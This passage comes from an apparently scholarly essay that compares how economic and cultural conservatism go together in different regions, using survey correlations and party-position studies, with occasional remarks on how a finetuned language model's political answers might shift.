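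One possible reason is that people must disagree about culture before they can organise their politics around it. Even in Germany and Norway, which are among the least traditional countries, 43 and 34 per cent of people surveyed were on the traditional side of the midpoint. Where people are divided like this, parties of the economic right can appeal to traditionalists and parties of the economic left to progressives. Engaged voters then learn which economic policies go with their side of the cultural argument. In Bangladesh, nearly everyone gave the traditional answer, so there was little variation in cultural views for economic views to match.

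These comparisons can't show that development or liberal values cause a right-left structure. Rich, liberal countries differ from others in many ways, including how many parties they have and how those parties compete. Malka and colleagues call their explanation a working hypothesis.

Economic and social conservatism went together fairly closely among Finnish election candidates, but the relationship is at most slightly positive among highly engaged people in developed countries. If a finetuned model is following people in rich democracies, it is therefore more likely to be following their politicians and commentators than the wider group of politically engaged citizens.

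### Security, class and the political menu

Psychologists in the tradition that goes back to Adorno hold that people who need security defend both traditional conduct and the existing economic order. In 2003, Jost and colleagues combined several theories of this kind into what researchers now call the "rigidity of the right" account.

Malka and Soto (2015), in *Rigidity of the Economic Right?*, agree with the first half of this argument. Studies have consistently found that people with strong needs for security and certainty hold more traditional cultural views and are more likely to call themselves right-wing. The evidence on economics is much more mixed. Some studies of ordinary citizens have linked these needs with right-wing economic views, some have linked them with left-wing economic views, and others have found almost no relationship.

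Malka and Soto think two competing influences shape people's economic views. Welfare programmes and job protection offer security, so a person who badly wants it has a direct reason to support them. But in many countries, politicians and the media present free markets and tradition as one conservative package. Someone who follows politics may come to identify as a conservative because of their cultural views, and then adopt the economic positions that come with the label. Malka and Soto compare the available packages to a menu, so they call the direct attraction to economic protection "menu-independent" and the effect of the packages "menu-dependent".

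The two accounts lead to different predictions about people who pay little attention to politics. If security needs naturally lead to conservatism on both dimensions, these people should lean right on economics, or at least show no pattern if they know too little to recognise which policies suit them. If the menu brings free markets and tradition together, people who rarely see it should lean left on economics.

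*Do needs for security and certainty predict cultural and economic conservatism?* (2014), by Malka, Soto, Inzlicht and Lelkes, tested this with more than 70,000 people in fifty-one nations. On average, stronger needs for security went with right-wing cultural views and slightly left-wing economic views. Among people with little interest in politics, these needs tended to go with left-wing economic views wherever they lived. The needs went consistently with right-wing economic views only among politically engaged citizens of countries where a right-left structure was already common. Political knowledge therefore appears to move these citizens' economic views away from what their needs would otherwise favour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it merely helps people find the package that suits their needs.

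A 2013 experiment by Johnston and Wronski, which Malka and Soto describe, supports the same conclusion. Americans with strong needs for security favoured right-wing cultural policies whether or not the researchers told them which party supported those policies. But they were more likely to favour right-wing economic policies when the researchers presented those policies as Republican positions.

Malka and colleagues later found the same opposing effects in both survey waves that measured needs for security, 2005–07 and 2010–14. After they controlled for age, sex, education and income, these needs predicted right-wing answers on every cultural measure and left-wing answers on every economic measure. Education and income each predicted more liberal cultural views and more right-wing economic ones. Poverty gives people an obvious material reason to want redistribution, and working-class cultural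 conservatism is well established.

The measure of security needs is fairly crude. It combines answers to five statements about personal values, and those answers don't correlate strongly with one another. One statement is about following customs handed down by religion or family, which is close to cultural conservatism, so part of the link with cultural views may come from this overlap. The overlap doesn't affect the link with left-wing economics, which is the result that most directly contradicts the rigidity account.

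### Is the positive link American?

The United States has one of the clearest right-left structures in the data. In the four American surveys between 1995 and 2011, the correlation between views on sexual morality and views on social welfare was between 0.15 and 0.19, compared with an international average of −0.027. The next table compares the United States with six other rich democracies, using the most recent survey that Malka and colleagues report for each pair of measures.

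| Country | Sexual morality and welfare | Sexual morality and ownership | Immigration and welfare | Women's role and welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.171 (2011) | 0.104 (2011) | −0.005 (2006) | 0.106 (2011) |
| Britain | 0.075 (2005) | 0.033 (1998) | no figure | 0.116 (2005) |
| Canada | 0.063 (2006) | 0.057 (2006) | 0.101 (2006) | 0.030 (2006) |
| Australia | −0.047 (2012) | 0.043 (2012) | 0.063 (2005) | 0.003 (2012) |
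| New Zealand | 0.049 (2011) | 0.030 (2011) | −0.030 (2004) | 0.085 (2011) |
| Sweden | 0.060 (2011) | 0.062 (2011) | 0.112 (2006) | 0.022 (2011) |
| Germany | −0.083 (2013) | 0.030 (2013) | −0.096 (2006) | 0.017 (2013) |

In surveys of this size, a correlation within about 0.05 of zero could easily be due to chance. Even so, the table gives little support to the idea that English-speaking countries share a single bundle of views. British and Canadian opinion leans towards a right-left structure, but less strongly than American opinion does on sexual morality. Most of the figures for Australia and New Zealand are indistinguishable from zero. Sweden, where English is not the main language, has a pattern much like Canada's.

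The positive link also appears outside the United States, in some surveys from Spain and Norway. Chile's 2011 survey has a higher correlation between sexual morality and social welfare (0.216) than any of the American ones. The United States stands out because its link between sexual morality and welfare is fairly strong and stays about the same from one survey to the next.

Immigration is an exception. Among Americans, the correlation between views on immigration and social welfare was 0.129 in 1995, 0.068 in 1999 and −0.005 in 2006. By 2006, Americans who wanted tight limits on foreign workers were no more likely than anyone else to oppose welfare, whereas in Canada and Sweden the two views went together. A model that followed the American public of 2006 would therefore become more conservative on abortion after free-market finetuning but would barely change on immigration. A model that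 followed Swedes would shift more on immigration than on abortion.

Even the strongest American correlation, 0.17 between views on sexual morality and social welfare, is weak. Suppose we split Americans at the population midpoint on each issue. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 55 per cent of people are on the same side on both issues and 45 per cent are on opposite sides. If American answers contained as much random error as the international average, correcting for it would raise the correlation to about 0.37. Nearly four in ten Americans would still be conservative on one issue and liberal on the other.

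### How Americans came to hold the bundle

Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, traced how American opinion on forty-seven issues changed between 1972 and 2004. They used the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys. They distinguished between people's opinions lining up more closely with their party and their opinions on different issues lining up more closely with each other.

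Suppose a Democrat in 1972 opposes abortion and supports government health insurance. If this person later joins the Republicans because of abortion, party membership becomes a better guide to opinions on abortion. But the person still holds the same two opinions, so the correlation between opinions on those issues across the population doesn't change.

Baldassarri and Gelman found that Americans' views on issues became tied to their party faster than to each other. The average correlation between an issue and party membership rose by 0.05 per decade. For moral issues such as abortion and gay rights, which had almost no connection with party in the early 1970s, it rose by 0.08 per decade. The average correlation between one issue and another was 0.15, and it rose by 0.02 per decade. In 2004, only 6 per cent of respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative, opposed abortion,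 and held conservative views on both affirmative action and health policy.

Views on moral and civil rights issues became more consistent among people interested in politics and among the richest third of the population. The poorest third changed much less. The parties had moved apart since the early 1970s, as conservative Southern Democrats and moderate Republicans became rarer in Congress. This fits Converse's account of how packages of ideas spread. Malka and colleagues also cite 2014 research by Noel, which found that American public intellectuals tended to put such packages together before politicians adopted them.

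Opinions on different issues seem to have become much more correlated after 2004. In *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, Grossmann (2019) interviewed the sociologist Austin Kozlowski, who had extended the same analysis to 2016 with James Murphy. Kozlowski and Murphy found that correlations between issues rose sharply, with the largest jump in 2012. They also rose among people without a college education and people with little interest in politics, whose opinions had previously shown few signs of sorting from left to right. Kozlowski pointed out that the timing rules out Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as the cause.

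Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens?*, found a steadier trend that began earlier. Hare used election surveys from 1980 to 2016 and estimated how closely each issue fitted a single left-right dimension. The simplest model of this type, for a question with two possible answers, is

P(conservative answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(θ − d)))

Here θ is a person's position from left to right, and *d* is the position at which a person is equally likely to give either answer. The value of *b* shows how sharply the issue divides people along this dimension. For someone at θ = 1 on an issue with *d* = 0, the probability of a conservative answer is 62 per cent if *b* is 0.5 and 88 per cent if *b* is 2. If *b* is zero, a person's position does not help predict the answer.

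Hare's version lets the connection between each issue and the dimension change over time. Economic issues remained tied to the dimension, while social and cultural issues became more closely tied to it. This happened among people at every level of political sophistication, and the gap between those with low or moderate levels and the most sophisticated was narrowing.

Different methods may partly explain the difference in timing. Baldassarri and Gelman correlated answers to individual questions, which contain a lot of random error, whereas Hare's model combines information from many questions. Baldassarri and Gelman note that averaging several questions on a subject gives stronger correlations between subjects. Both studies show that the link between economic and cultural views in the American public is fairly new and that it appeared first among the people who pay the most attention to politics.

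In the 2020 election survey, Abramowitz finds that one liberal-conservative dimension largely explains Americans' views on the welfare state, abortion, gay and transgender rights, race, immigration, gun control and climate change. This includes views on immigration, which were no longer connected with views on welfare in the 2006 World Values Survey. The most recent American survey that Malka and colleagues used is from 2011, a year before the largest jump that Kozlowski and Murphy found, so their figures probably understate how closely Americans' economic and cultural views now match.

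### Voters whose bundle has no party

In Western Europe, many parties pair right-wing economic views with right-wing cultural views, or left-wing with left-wing, but a considerable share of the electorate would prefer another combination. Political scientists call people who hold conservative cultural views and want redistribution "left-authoritarians". According to research by Lefkofridi, Wagner and Willmann (2014), cited by Malka and colleagues, these voters' views are "consistently and strikingly unrepresented by any party".

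Such voters often have to choose between a party that shares their economic views and one that shares their cultural views. Some radical right parties have tried to attract them by moving left on economics. These parties often appeal to voters by promising generous benefits only to people they consider true members of the nation, which may help explain why opposition to immigration goes with left-wing economics more often than the other cultural attitudes do.

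The English-speaking countries also have voters who combine cultural conservatism with left-wing economics. *Who Is Open to Authoritarian Governance within Western Democracies?* (2020) found that in seven of fourteen Western democracies, including all five English-speaking ones, these people were more open to authoritarian government than people with other combinations of views. The article also cites a study by Carmines, Ensley and Wagner, in which Republicans with this combination were the most likely to support Trump in the 2016 primaries. Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older Americans, while campaigning against immigration.

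## Why is the link reversed in post-communist Europe?

Voters who want both tradition and redistribution are a sizeable minority in Western Europe. In most countries that had communist governments during the Cold War, people with more traditional cultural views tend to be slightly further left on economics. Malka and colleagues found a significantly negative correlation between cultural and economic conservatism in 52 to 84 per cent of these countries, depending on which pair of attitudes they compared, and a significantly positive one in at most 7 per cent. In the rest of the world, 23 to 46 per cent of countries had significantly negative correlations and 10 to 28 per cent had significantly positive ones.

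The average correlation between views on sexual morality and social welfare was −0.088 in twenty-seven post-communist countries and −0.004 in seventy-one others, so the post-communist countries account for nearly all of the negative worldwide average. For immigration and business ownership, the average was −0.118 in the post-communist countries and −0.031 elsewhere. Opponents of immigration therefore lean towards state ownership in both groups, but less strongly outside the post-communist one. The post-communist group includes former Soviet republics outside Europe, such as Armenia and Kazakhstan.

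A different survey shows the same contrast. Hadarics (2017), in *Conservation Motivation, Social Equality and Left-Right Ideological Preferences*, used the 2012 European Social Survey to compare Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. In the eastern countries, people who wanted the government to reduce income differences were more likely to think that immigrants make their country a worse place to live. When right-wing answers are scored high on both questions, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.17 in the East and almost exactly zero in the West. The correlation between views on reducing income differences and views on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish is about −0.03 in the East and 0.05 in the West. Each sample pools four countries, so differences between countries may contribute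 to these figures. Still, the eastern link between economics and immigration is about as strong as the American link between welfare and sexual morality, but in the opposite direction.

### Attachment to the old order

Communist governments kept incomes more equal than market economies did, and they also suppressed dissent and unconventional ways of living. People who grew up under them were used to a state-run economy. Malka and colleagues suggest that those who valued order and custom may be drawn to economic equality because it is familiar, just as they are drawn to traditional morality.

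If cautious people prefer what is familiar, they should favour redistribution in Warsaw and free markets in Houston. The protection that welfare offers should appeal to them in any country.

Hadarics's comparison is the most direct test of this idea. The survey described imaginary people and asked respondents how much they resembled each one. Two descriptions were of someone who follows customs or obeys rules, and two were of someone who likes creativity or novelty. Hadarics combined the answers into a measure of attachment to custom and estimated its relationship to support for equality. In both eastern and western countries, people more attached to custom were less accepting of gay people, immigrants and minorities. In the eastern countries they were also clearly more in favour of reducing income differences, with a coefficient of 0.442. The western coefficient was 0.050, statistically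 indistinguishable from zero.

The result fits the familiarity argument, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives. Hadarics's model doesn't adjust for age or income. Older and poorer people in the region may be more attached to custom and may also have lost more when state industries closed. If so, some of the apparent effect of custom is due to material interest. The western result is also ambiguous, because the direct appeal of welfare and the political menu that Malka and Soto describe could cancel each other out and leave a coefficient near zero.

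Earlier evidence only partly supports the familiarity argument. *Psychological needs and values underlying left-right political orientation* (Thorisdottir, Jost and colleagues, 2007) covers nineteen countries. It reports that people with a stronger need for security were further right in Western Europe and further left in Eastern Europe. People more open to new experience were further left in the West and further right in the East, but they preferred greater equality in both regions. If familiarity were the whole explanation, open-minded people in the East should have been more willing to give up equality.

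Views on women's work fit better, because communist governments wanted women in paid employment. People attached to the old order therefore had less reason to think that men deserve jobs first. Of the cultural attitudes, this one has the weakest link to economics in post-communist countries, with an average correlation of −0.030 with social welfare and −0.043 with business ownership.

### Markets and open politics arrived together

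Political scientists have mostly explained the reversal by looking at parties. In *The Formation of Party Systems in East Central Europe*, Kitschelt (1992) argued that parties compete over whether to keep the existing system of property and distribution. In *Party Competition and European Integration in the East and West*, Marks, Hooghe and colleagues (2006) reasoned that people who benefit from the existing system defend traditional values and a narrow idea of who belongs to the nation because they don't want newcomers to enter politics and change that system.

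People who defend the existing economic system also defend tradition. In Western Europe that system is capitalism, so they combine tradition with free markets, whereas in Eastern Europe in 1989 it was state ownership, so they combined tradition with state control. Their opponents in the East wanted both private business and free elections because the communist state had denied them both. This explanation implies that the eastern link between state control and tradition should weaken as capitalism becomes the system that people want to defend.

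Marks and colleagues tested the difference between East and West with a 2002 survey of 238 experts, who judged the positions of 98 western and 73 eastern parties. One scale covered economics. The other ran from "Gal", for green, alternative and libertarian, to "Tan", for traditionalist, authoritarian and nationalist. With the right scored high on both scales and larger parties given more weight, the correlation was 0.64 in the West and −0.45 in the East. (Marks and colleagues print these figures with the signs reversed, because their cultural scale gives liberal parties the high scores.)

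Of the 98 western parties, 81 were either economically left-wing and culturally liberal or economically right-wing and culturally traditional. Of the 73 eastern parties, 50 were either left-wing and traditional or right-wing and liberal, and only five were left-wing and liberal.

Most party families, including social democrats, Christian democrats, conservatives and liberals, held similar positions in East and West. The contrast came mainly from the radical left, farmers' parties and the radical right, all of which were further left on economics or more traditional in the East. There, they competed for those who had lost most from the transition from communism, such as manual workers, the unemployed, the elderly and the rural population. Many of these parties had no sympathy for communism. According to Marks and colleagues, they combined state protection with tradition because that combination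 was furthest from liberal capitalism.

### Did voters learn the bundle from parties?

The link between economics and culture was much stronger among eastern parties than among the eastern public. A correlation of −0.45 means that about 20 per cent of the variation in parties' cultural positions goes along with variation in their economic positions. Among the public, the figure is around 1 per cent for the two pairs of attitudes above. Part of the gap comes from measurement, since the average judgement of several experts contains less random error than one person's survey answer. Parties also have to publish and defend programmes, which most voters never do.

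Even people who pay little attention to politics seem to hold the eastern bundle, though parties may have strengthened it on some issues. Converse's account of packages suggests that politicians put the bundle together and voters then learned it, so the people who follow politics most closely should show the reversed link most clearly. Malka and colleagues tested whether the gap between post-communist countries and the rest was wider among politically engaged people, and found that it was significantly wider for only two of the six pairs of attitudes.

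In the United States, by contrast, the left-right structure appeared first among people interested in politics and later spread. A language model trained mainly on political writing would therefore be exposed to much of what engaged Americans think, but perhaps to much less of what made a pensioner in eastern Poland favour both the Church and the state pension.

### Law and Justice in Poland

Law and Justice, a nationalist party with close ties to the Catholic Church, governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. In April 2016 its government began paying families 500 złoty a month for every child after the first, regardless of income, and for the first child in poorer families. In July 2019 it extended the payment to all children. In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that abortion in cases of severe fetal abnormality was unconstitutional, which removed the legal basis for nearly all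 the abortions that Polish hospitals had been performing. Members of parliament, most of them from Law and Justice, had brought the case, and the party's majority had chosen most of the judges.

An American would probably call the first policy, the child benefit, left-wing and the second right-wing. A Polish traditionalist can see them as one policy, since both are meant to support families and encourage births. The child benefit redistributes money, but the party could defend it with the same arguments about family and nation that it used on cultural issues.

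Poland also shows that attachment to communism can't explain every case. The founders of Law and Justice came out of the anti-communist opposition, and the party has campaigned against the influence of former communists, yet it offers economic protection. This fits the argument that traditionalist parties compete for people who lost from market reform, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are defending the communist order.

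The labels "left" and "right" are especially unreliable here. In *When Left Is Right*, Tavits and Letki (2009) studied government spending in thirteen post-communist democracies between 1989 and 2004, with detailed accounts of Hungary and Poland. They argue that left-wing parties had stronger incentives and better opportunities to tighten budgets, while right-wing parties had to spend more to relieve hardship. Their data on total, health and education spending supported this. The study shows that right-wing parties in the region had run generous budgets before Law and Justice introduced its child benefit, though it doesn't measure cultural views.

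Voters use these labels in equally unfamiliar ways. Hadarics cites several Polish studies that linked authoritarian attitudes or a strong wish for certainty to right-wing preferences, but research across the region finds no consistent relationship. *Political Conservatism and Left–Right Orientation in 28 Eastern and Western European Countries*, a study of two rounds of the European Social Survey, found that resistance to change correlated with right-wing orientation in the West. In former communist countries, the relationship was positive, negative or absent depending on the country, and it shifted between 2006 and 2008.

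A Polish supporter of Law and Justice might therefore tell a pollster that they are on the right, and so would Carol, the hypothetical conservative. The two would agree about abortion but disagree about the welfare state. A test that only places a model between left and right could not distinguish between their views.

### Eastern countries with a Western pattern

The pooled figures for eastern parties hide large differences between countries. Rovny (2012), in *Ethnic Minorities and Left Party Response*, examined fourteen countries with later rounds of the same series of expert surveys. Only in Bulgaria, Romania and Serbia did parties line up as earlier research had led people to expect, with a traditionalist left that descended from the communists facing a liberal, pro-market right. The other eleven countries fell into four groups:

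| Countries | What parties mainly disagreed about | How they combined economics and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, Slovakia | Economics | Cultural differences mattered less |
| Hungary, Poland, Lithuania | Culture | The right was traditional and leaned left on economics |
| Estonia, Latvia | Economics | Several parties were left-wing and culturally liberal |
| Bosnia, Croatia, Macedonia, Slovenia | Culture | The main left-wing parties were always culturally liberal |

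Rovny traces much of this variety to ethnic minorities. Three communist federations, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, broke up in the early 1990s. In some of the new states, the largest minority belonged to the nation that had dominated the federation, as Russians did in Estonia and Latvia. The local communist party had included members of both nationalities, so its left-wing successors naturally attracted people who had suddenly become a minority. Those parties defended minority rights and, in Rovny's account, took up liberal positions more generally. The right then came to defend the majority's language and nation, which produced a pattern close to Western Europe's.

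Where the main minority had no such connection with the federation, the left had no reason to protect it. Many of these minorities came from nations that had ruled or threatened the majority before communism, as Hungarians had in Slovakia. Left-wing parties whose ideology communism had discredited could win votes by turning to nationalism. Rovny expects both effects to be stronger where the population is more ethnically divided, because the issue matters more to voters there.

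The experts' ratings are consistent with this in Estonia, Latvia and the four countries from the former Yugoslavia in the table's last row. In both groups, left-wing parties supported ethnic minorities significantly more than right-wing parties did. But fourteen countries are a small sample for testing a theory with several parts. Support for a minority is also only one cultural position, and a party that defends Russian speakers in Latvia could easily oppose same-sex marriage.

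Public opinion was more uniform across countries than party competition. Malka and colleagues found a significantly negative correlation between views on immigration and business ownership in twenty-one of the twenty-five post-communist countries with data. Because there were only four exceptions, people who opposed immigration tended to favour state ownership in at least two of the six countries where Rovny found left-wing parties more supportive of minorities. Many of the public surveys date from the 1990s and Rovny's party data from 2006 and 2010, so opinion may have changed in between. Even so, the comparison is further evidence that voters did not simply copy their parties.

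### Younger voters and newer parties

If familiarity with communism causes the reversal, the reversal should be weaker among people too young to remember communism. *Not Your Mama's Ideology (But Close)* tests this with European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2023 and new surveys in three countries. It finds differences between generations that its subtitle calls "modest". Direct memory of communism is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the reversal persists. Parents may pass on their views, or each generation may face the same economic insecurities.

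A person's year of birth is the survey year minus their age, so researchers comparing generations have to make assumptions to separate the effect of growing up after communism from the effects of being young and of living through a particular period. A large change that affected everyone at once could also leave only a modest difference between generations.

The correlations within individual countries change somewhat over time, though not steadily. In Armenia, the correlation between views on sexual morality and social welfare went from −0.189 in 1997 to −0.041 in 2011, according to Malka and colleagues. In Azerbaijan, it went from −0.149 to −0.071 over the same years. But in Albania, the correlation between views on immigration and business ownership went from 0.131 in 1998 to −0.140 in 2002. Inherited attitudes are unlikely to reverse in four years, so comparisons between two surveys of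 one country need caution.

Among parties, the radical right shows the clearest sign of movement. For *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) asked 609 political scientists to place 279 parties in thirty-one countries. In the early 2000s, most eastern radical right parties were on the economic left. Since then, some have moved to the centre or centre-right, and new parties have appeared that combine extreme cultural conservatism with free markets, such as Konfederacja in Poland and Resni.ca in Slovenia.

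The larger parties have not followed. Rovny and colleagues still place Law and Justice and Hungary's Fidesz on the economic left. Most changes in the eastern radical right's average position from one survey to the next are not statistically significant, and the clearest result is that its parties now differ more from one another. The change is also limited to one party family, so it can't show that eastern party systems as a whole have adopted the Western pattern.

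If free-market training led a model to give more anti-abortion answers in Polish, the shift would run against the general tendency of public opinion in post-communist countries. But it wouldn't prove that the model had carried an American bundle of views into another language, because Polish supporters of free markets include Konfederacja's voters as well as cultural liberals like Marek. A model that had learned mostly from text by Konfederacja's supporters could move to the cultural right without following Americans.

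## How are the views bundled in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East?

Attachment to a communist past is one explanation for the reversed link in Eastern Europe. China is another test of that explanation, because its communist party still governs but has spent more than forty years introducing markets. Chinese supporters of state control tend to hold traditional values, but a similar link appears in Taiwan, which has never had a communist government. Many other countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East differ from China and from one another, and a few have much the same right-left structure as the United States.

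### China and its neighbours

Pan and Xu (2018), in *China's Ideological Spectrum*, used answers from 460,532 people who completed an online political quiz between 2012 and 2014. Graduate students and researchers at Peking University wrote the quiz's fifty statements, such as "If the price of pork is too high, the government should intervene" and "The modern Chinese society needs Confucianism". Most respondents were young men, so Pan and Xu drew a sample of 10,000 of the respondents to match China's urban population by age, sex and province.

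The researchers sorted the statements into seven subjects and compared all 877 ways of grouping those subjects. Each statistical model assumed that a single underlying attitude drives the answers within a group. Of the models that gave usable estimates, the best had three groups: nationalism alone, political institutions with individual freedom, and three economic subjects with traditional values. The last group follows a protection-freedom structure, in which people who wanted the state to control prices and own important industries also tended to favour Confucian teaching, while supporters of markets tended to be more accepting of sexual freedom and same-sex marriage.

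The three attitudes were also closely related. People who favoured markets were more likely to want multiparty elections and less likely to be nationalistic. Pan and Xu described "one dominant, coherent ideological spectrum" in an early poster, but in the published article they favoured three dimensions, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. They suspect these figures are too high, and a simpler calculation gave 0.69 to 0.75.

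Even so, these attitudes are a fairly poor guide to what any one person thinks. Predictions based only on the average response to each statement correctly identify whether people agreed with it 61 per cent of the time. Adding each person's position on the main dimension raises this to 69 per cent, compared with 79 per cent in two American studies that Pan and Xu cite.

Newer surveys show a similar pattern. For *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism* (2025), Pan and Xu surveyed 1,438 urban adults in 2018 and another 891 in 2019. People who supported markets more tended to be less nationalist (correlations of −0.47 and −0.43) and more politically liberal (about 0.5). More nationalist people tended to hold more traditional values (0.37 and 0.40). These correlations are much stronger than most in the World Values Survey, partly because each score averages seven or fourteen answers.

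Answers to the questions on social equality, which covered redistribution and gender, had little connection with answers to the other questions. In China, wanting state-owned companies and wanting a more equal society seem largely separate. World Values Survey figures for China in 2012, reported by Malka and colleagues, fit this. Traditional views on sexual morality went with support for government ownership (−0.075) but had no significant link with views on welfare (0.045).

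In Taiwan, the correlation between views on sexual morality and business ownership was −0.242 in 1994, −0.111 in 2006 and −0.120 in 2012. The pattern is partly reversed in South Korea, where people who thought men should have more right to scarce jobs were more likely to hold right-wing views on welfare. This link was significant in three of five surveys between 1990 and 2010. Since all three societies share a Confucian heritage, that heritage alone doesn't determine how people combine economic and cultural views.

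If a model finetuned on free-market answers followed the pattern of Chinese opinion, it would become less nationalistic and more favourable to multiparty elections. American conservatives, by contrast, usually combine support for free markets with strong patriotism. Questions about national pride could therefore help distinguish the two bundles.

### India

Chhibber and Verma (2018), in *Ideology and Identity*, argue that the Western European idea of ideology doesn't suit many multiethnic countries. They think Indians disagree mainly about how far the state should dominate and regulate society, which they call statism, and about whether and how it should accommodate marginalised groups and protect minorities, which they call recognition. One form of recognition is reserving public jobs for lower castes.

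According to Scroll.in's *How India votes*, Chhibber and Verma used election studies from 1967 to 2014 to score voters on statism and recognition, from −2 for strong support to +2 for strong opposition. Supporters of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that has governed since 2014, and of its predecessor consistently opposed a more active state. Supporters of left-wing parties favoured one, and Congress party supporters fell in between. Class and caste did not fully explain these differences, since poor BJP voters opposed both statism and recognition while poor Congress voters supported both.

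Statism includes state intervention in social customs as well as in the economy. In India, for example, people disagree about whether the state should make the Sabarimala temple admit women whom custom excludes. Marek, the hypothetical supporter of free markets and liberal culture, thinks the state should leave people alone. In India, that principle can protect religious tradition, because the state often tries to change it. A score that adds economic and social questions together can't show how closely the two are linked.

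*Economic Ideology in Indian Politics* (Verma and Chhibber, 2023) examined economic views separately, using election studies from 1996 to 2019. Its index covered questions such as whether the government should limit land ownership, privatise state companies and employ fewer people. BJP and Congress voters did not differ significantly, but party members did, with BJP members furthest to the right and communists furthest to the left. The 162 political scientists and journalists surveyed in 2022 also saw clear differences between the parties. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the left-wing parties' support for expanding labour rights slightly above 4, and the BJP's below 2.

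Verma and Chhibber think the economic disagreement among politicians hasn't reached voters because every party presents the state as the solution to poverty. Too few Indians want unrestricted markets for a party to win by promising them. Scroll.in, drawing on the 2018 book, had reported that voters were more sharply divided on economics in 2014 than ever before. Verma and Chhibber's later article is better evidence on this point because its index leaves out social customs.

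The index may make voters look more alike than they are, because Verma and Chhibber placed people who gave no opinion in the middle of the scale. About a third of respondents gave no opinion on economic questions in 2014. If a third of each party's voters are in the middle for this reason, the gap between the parties' averages is a third smaller than it would be among voters with opinions. Party members probably give an opinion more often, which could explain part of the contrast between members and voters.

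A model can learn at least two bundles of views from Indian politics. English-language commentary about parties would connect the BJP with private business and Hindu tradition, a combination fairly familiar to Americans. The average voter's views on privatisation are a much weaker guide to which party they support or how they view minorities.

### Islamic law and private piety

Findings from Muslim-majority countries seem to contradict one another. *The Egalitarian Face of Islamic Orthodoxy* (Davis and Robinson, 2006) used national surveys from Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Jordan, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and defined orthodoxy as wanting Islamic law to be the only legal foundation of the state. According to a Newswise press release on the study, *Religious Orthodoxy Associated with Support for Progressive Economic Reforms* (2006), orthodox people in all seven countries were more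 likely to want the government to support the poor, reduce inequality and own more businesses. They were also more conservative on gender, sexuality and the family.

Davis and Robinson explain both halves of this bundle with the idea of a religious community that controls how its members behave and also cares for their material needs. In the surveys, which date from 2000 to 2003, the link was stronger in the poorer countries.

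Pepinsky and Welborne (2011), in *Piety and Redistributive Preferences in the Muslim World*, tested a related claim with more than 24,000 respondents in twenty-five countries. They measured piety by a broad combination of religious beliefs rather than support for Islamic law. More pious Muslims were less likely to want the government to eliminate income inequality, but piety had no consistent link with wanting the government to take responsibility for the poor.

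Pepinsky and Welborne discuss the theory that religion works as a kind of insurance. A congregation may help a member who loses a job, and faith may make hardship easier to bear, so religious people need less from the state. Islam also requires Muslims to give part of their wealth to the needy, a payment called zakat, but people can accept this duty without trusting officials to collect the money. Villagers in Kedah, Malaysia, preferred to give voluntarily and called the official version "the ruler's zakat".

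The most recent evidence points further towards the market. Gouda (2026), in *Religion and Economic Attitudes in Arab Countries*, studied Muslims in ten Arab countries using surveys from 2005 to 2022. Gouda measured religiosity by combining how important religion was to people, how often they attended services and whether they called themselves religious, then compared people within the same country, holding constant their age, education, income and other characteristics.

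People who were more religious were more favourable to competition and to individuals providing for themselves, and slightly more favourable to private ownership, but their views on income equality were no different. The effects are small. A person one standard deviation more religious than average scored 0.217 higher on a ten-point question about competition and 0.115 higher on individual responsibility. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Gouda's earlier study of Egypt found that religious people saw competition as harmful and wanted the government to do more for the needy.

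These findings are compatible if piety and support for Islamic law are different things. A devout shopkeeper may give to charity and dislike taxes. Someone who wants the state to enforce religious law already accepts a powerful state, and may also want it to manage the economy. A researcher who counts both piety and support for Islamic law as "religious conservatism" could find it paired with either economic view, depending on the question asked.

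Religiosity is also distinct from the cultural dimension. Gouda cites a 2018 study by Diwan and Tzannatos in which more religious people in Arab countries were more pro-market and more patriarchal in their views on women and work. This resembles a right-left structure, but two attitudes can each correlate with religiosity without correlating with each other. In Morocco, the correlation between views on women's right to jobs and views on business ownership was −0.137 in 2001 and 0.151 in 2011, according to Malka and colleagues.

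Political parties in the Middle East and North Africa do little to link voters' views on economics with their views on religion and social issues. Wegner and Cavatorta (2018), in *Revisiting the Islamist–Secular divide*, combined three series of surveys covering Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Palestine, with around 3,000 respondents per country. Supporters of Islamist parties wanted a larger role for religion in politics than supporters of the secular left, and were more conservative about women. The two groups had almost identical views on economics, and both came disproportionately from the richer and better-educated part of the population.

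In Egypt, voters may have misjudged what the parties stood for. Masoud (2013), in *Arabs Want Redistribution, So Why Don't They Vote Left?*, argues that Islamists were more ambiguous about redistribution than the left was. But they belonged to large religious networks, which gave them far more chances than the left had to persuade voters that Islamists shared their economic views.

Islamist parties elsewhere differ on economic policy. Pepinsky and Welborne describe Indonesia's Prosperous Justice Party as campaigning for redistribution, while Turkey's Justice and Development Party calls itself centre-right. A language model that has learned about "Islamist politics" in general would have no single economic programme to associate with it.

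### Latin America

Some Latin American countries fit the American pattern well. For each country, the table uses the most recent survey for which Malka and colleagues report correlations. A positive correlation means that people with free-market views tend to hold traditional moral views. The last column gives average disapproval of abortion and homosexuality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Country | Sexual morality and welfare | Sexual morality and ownership | Average disapproval |
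|---|---|---|---|
| Chile (2011) | 0.216 | 0.140 | 0.61 |
| Argentina (2013) | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.60 |
| Mexico (2012) | −0.005 | 0.048 | 0.72 |
| Brazil (2014) | −0.041 | −0.033 | 0.73 |
| Peru (2012) | −0.051 | −0.020 | 0.77 |
| Colombia (2012) | −0.021 | −0.008 | 0.82 |
| Ecuador (2013) | −0.094 | 0.104 | 0.83 |

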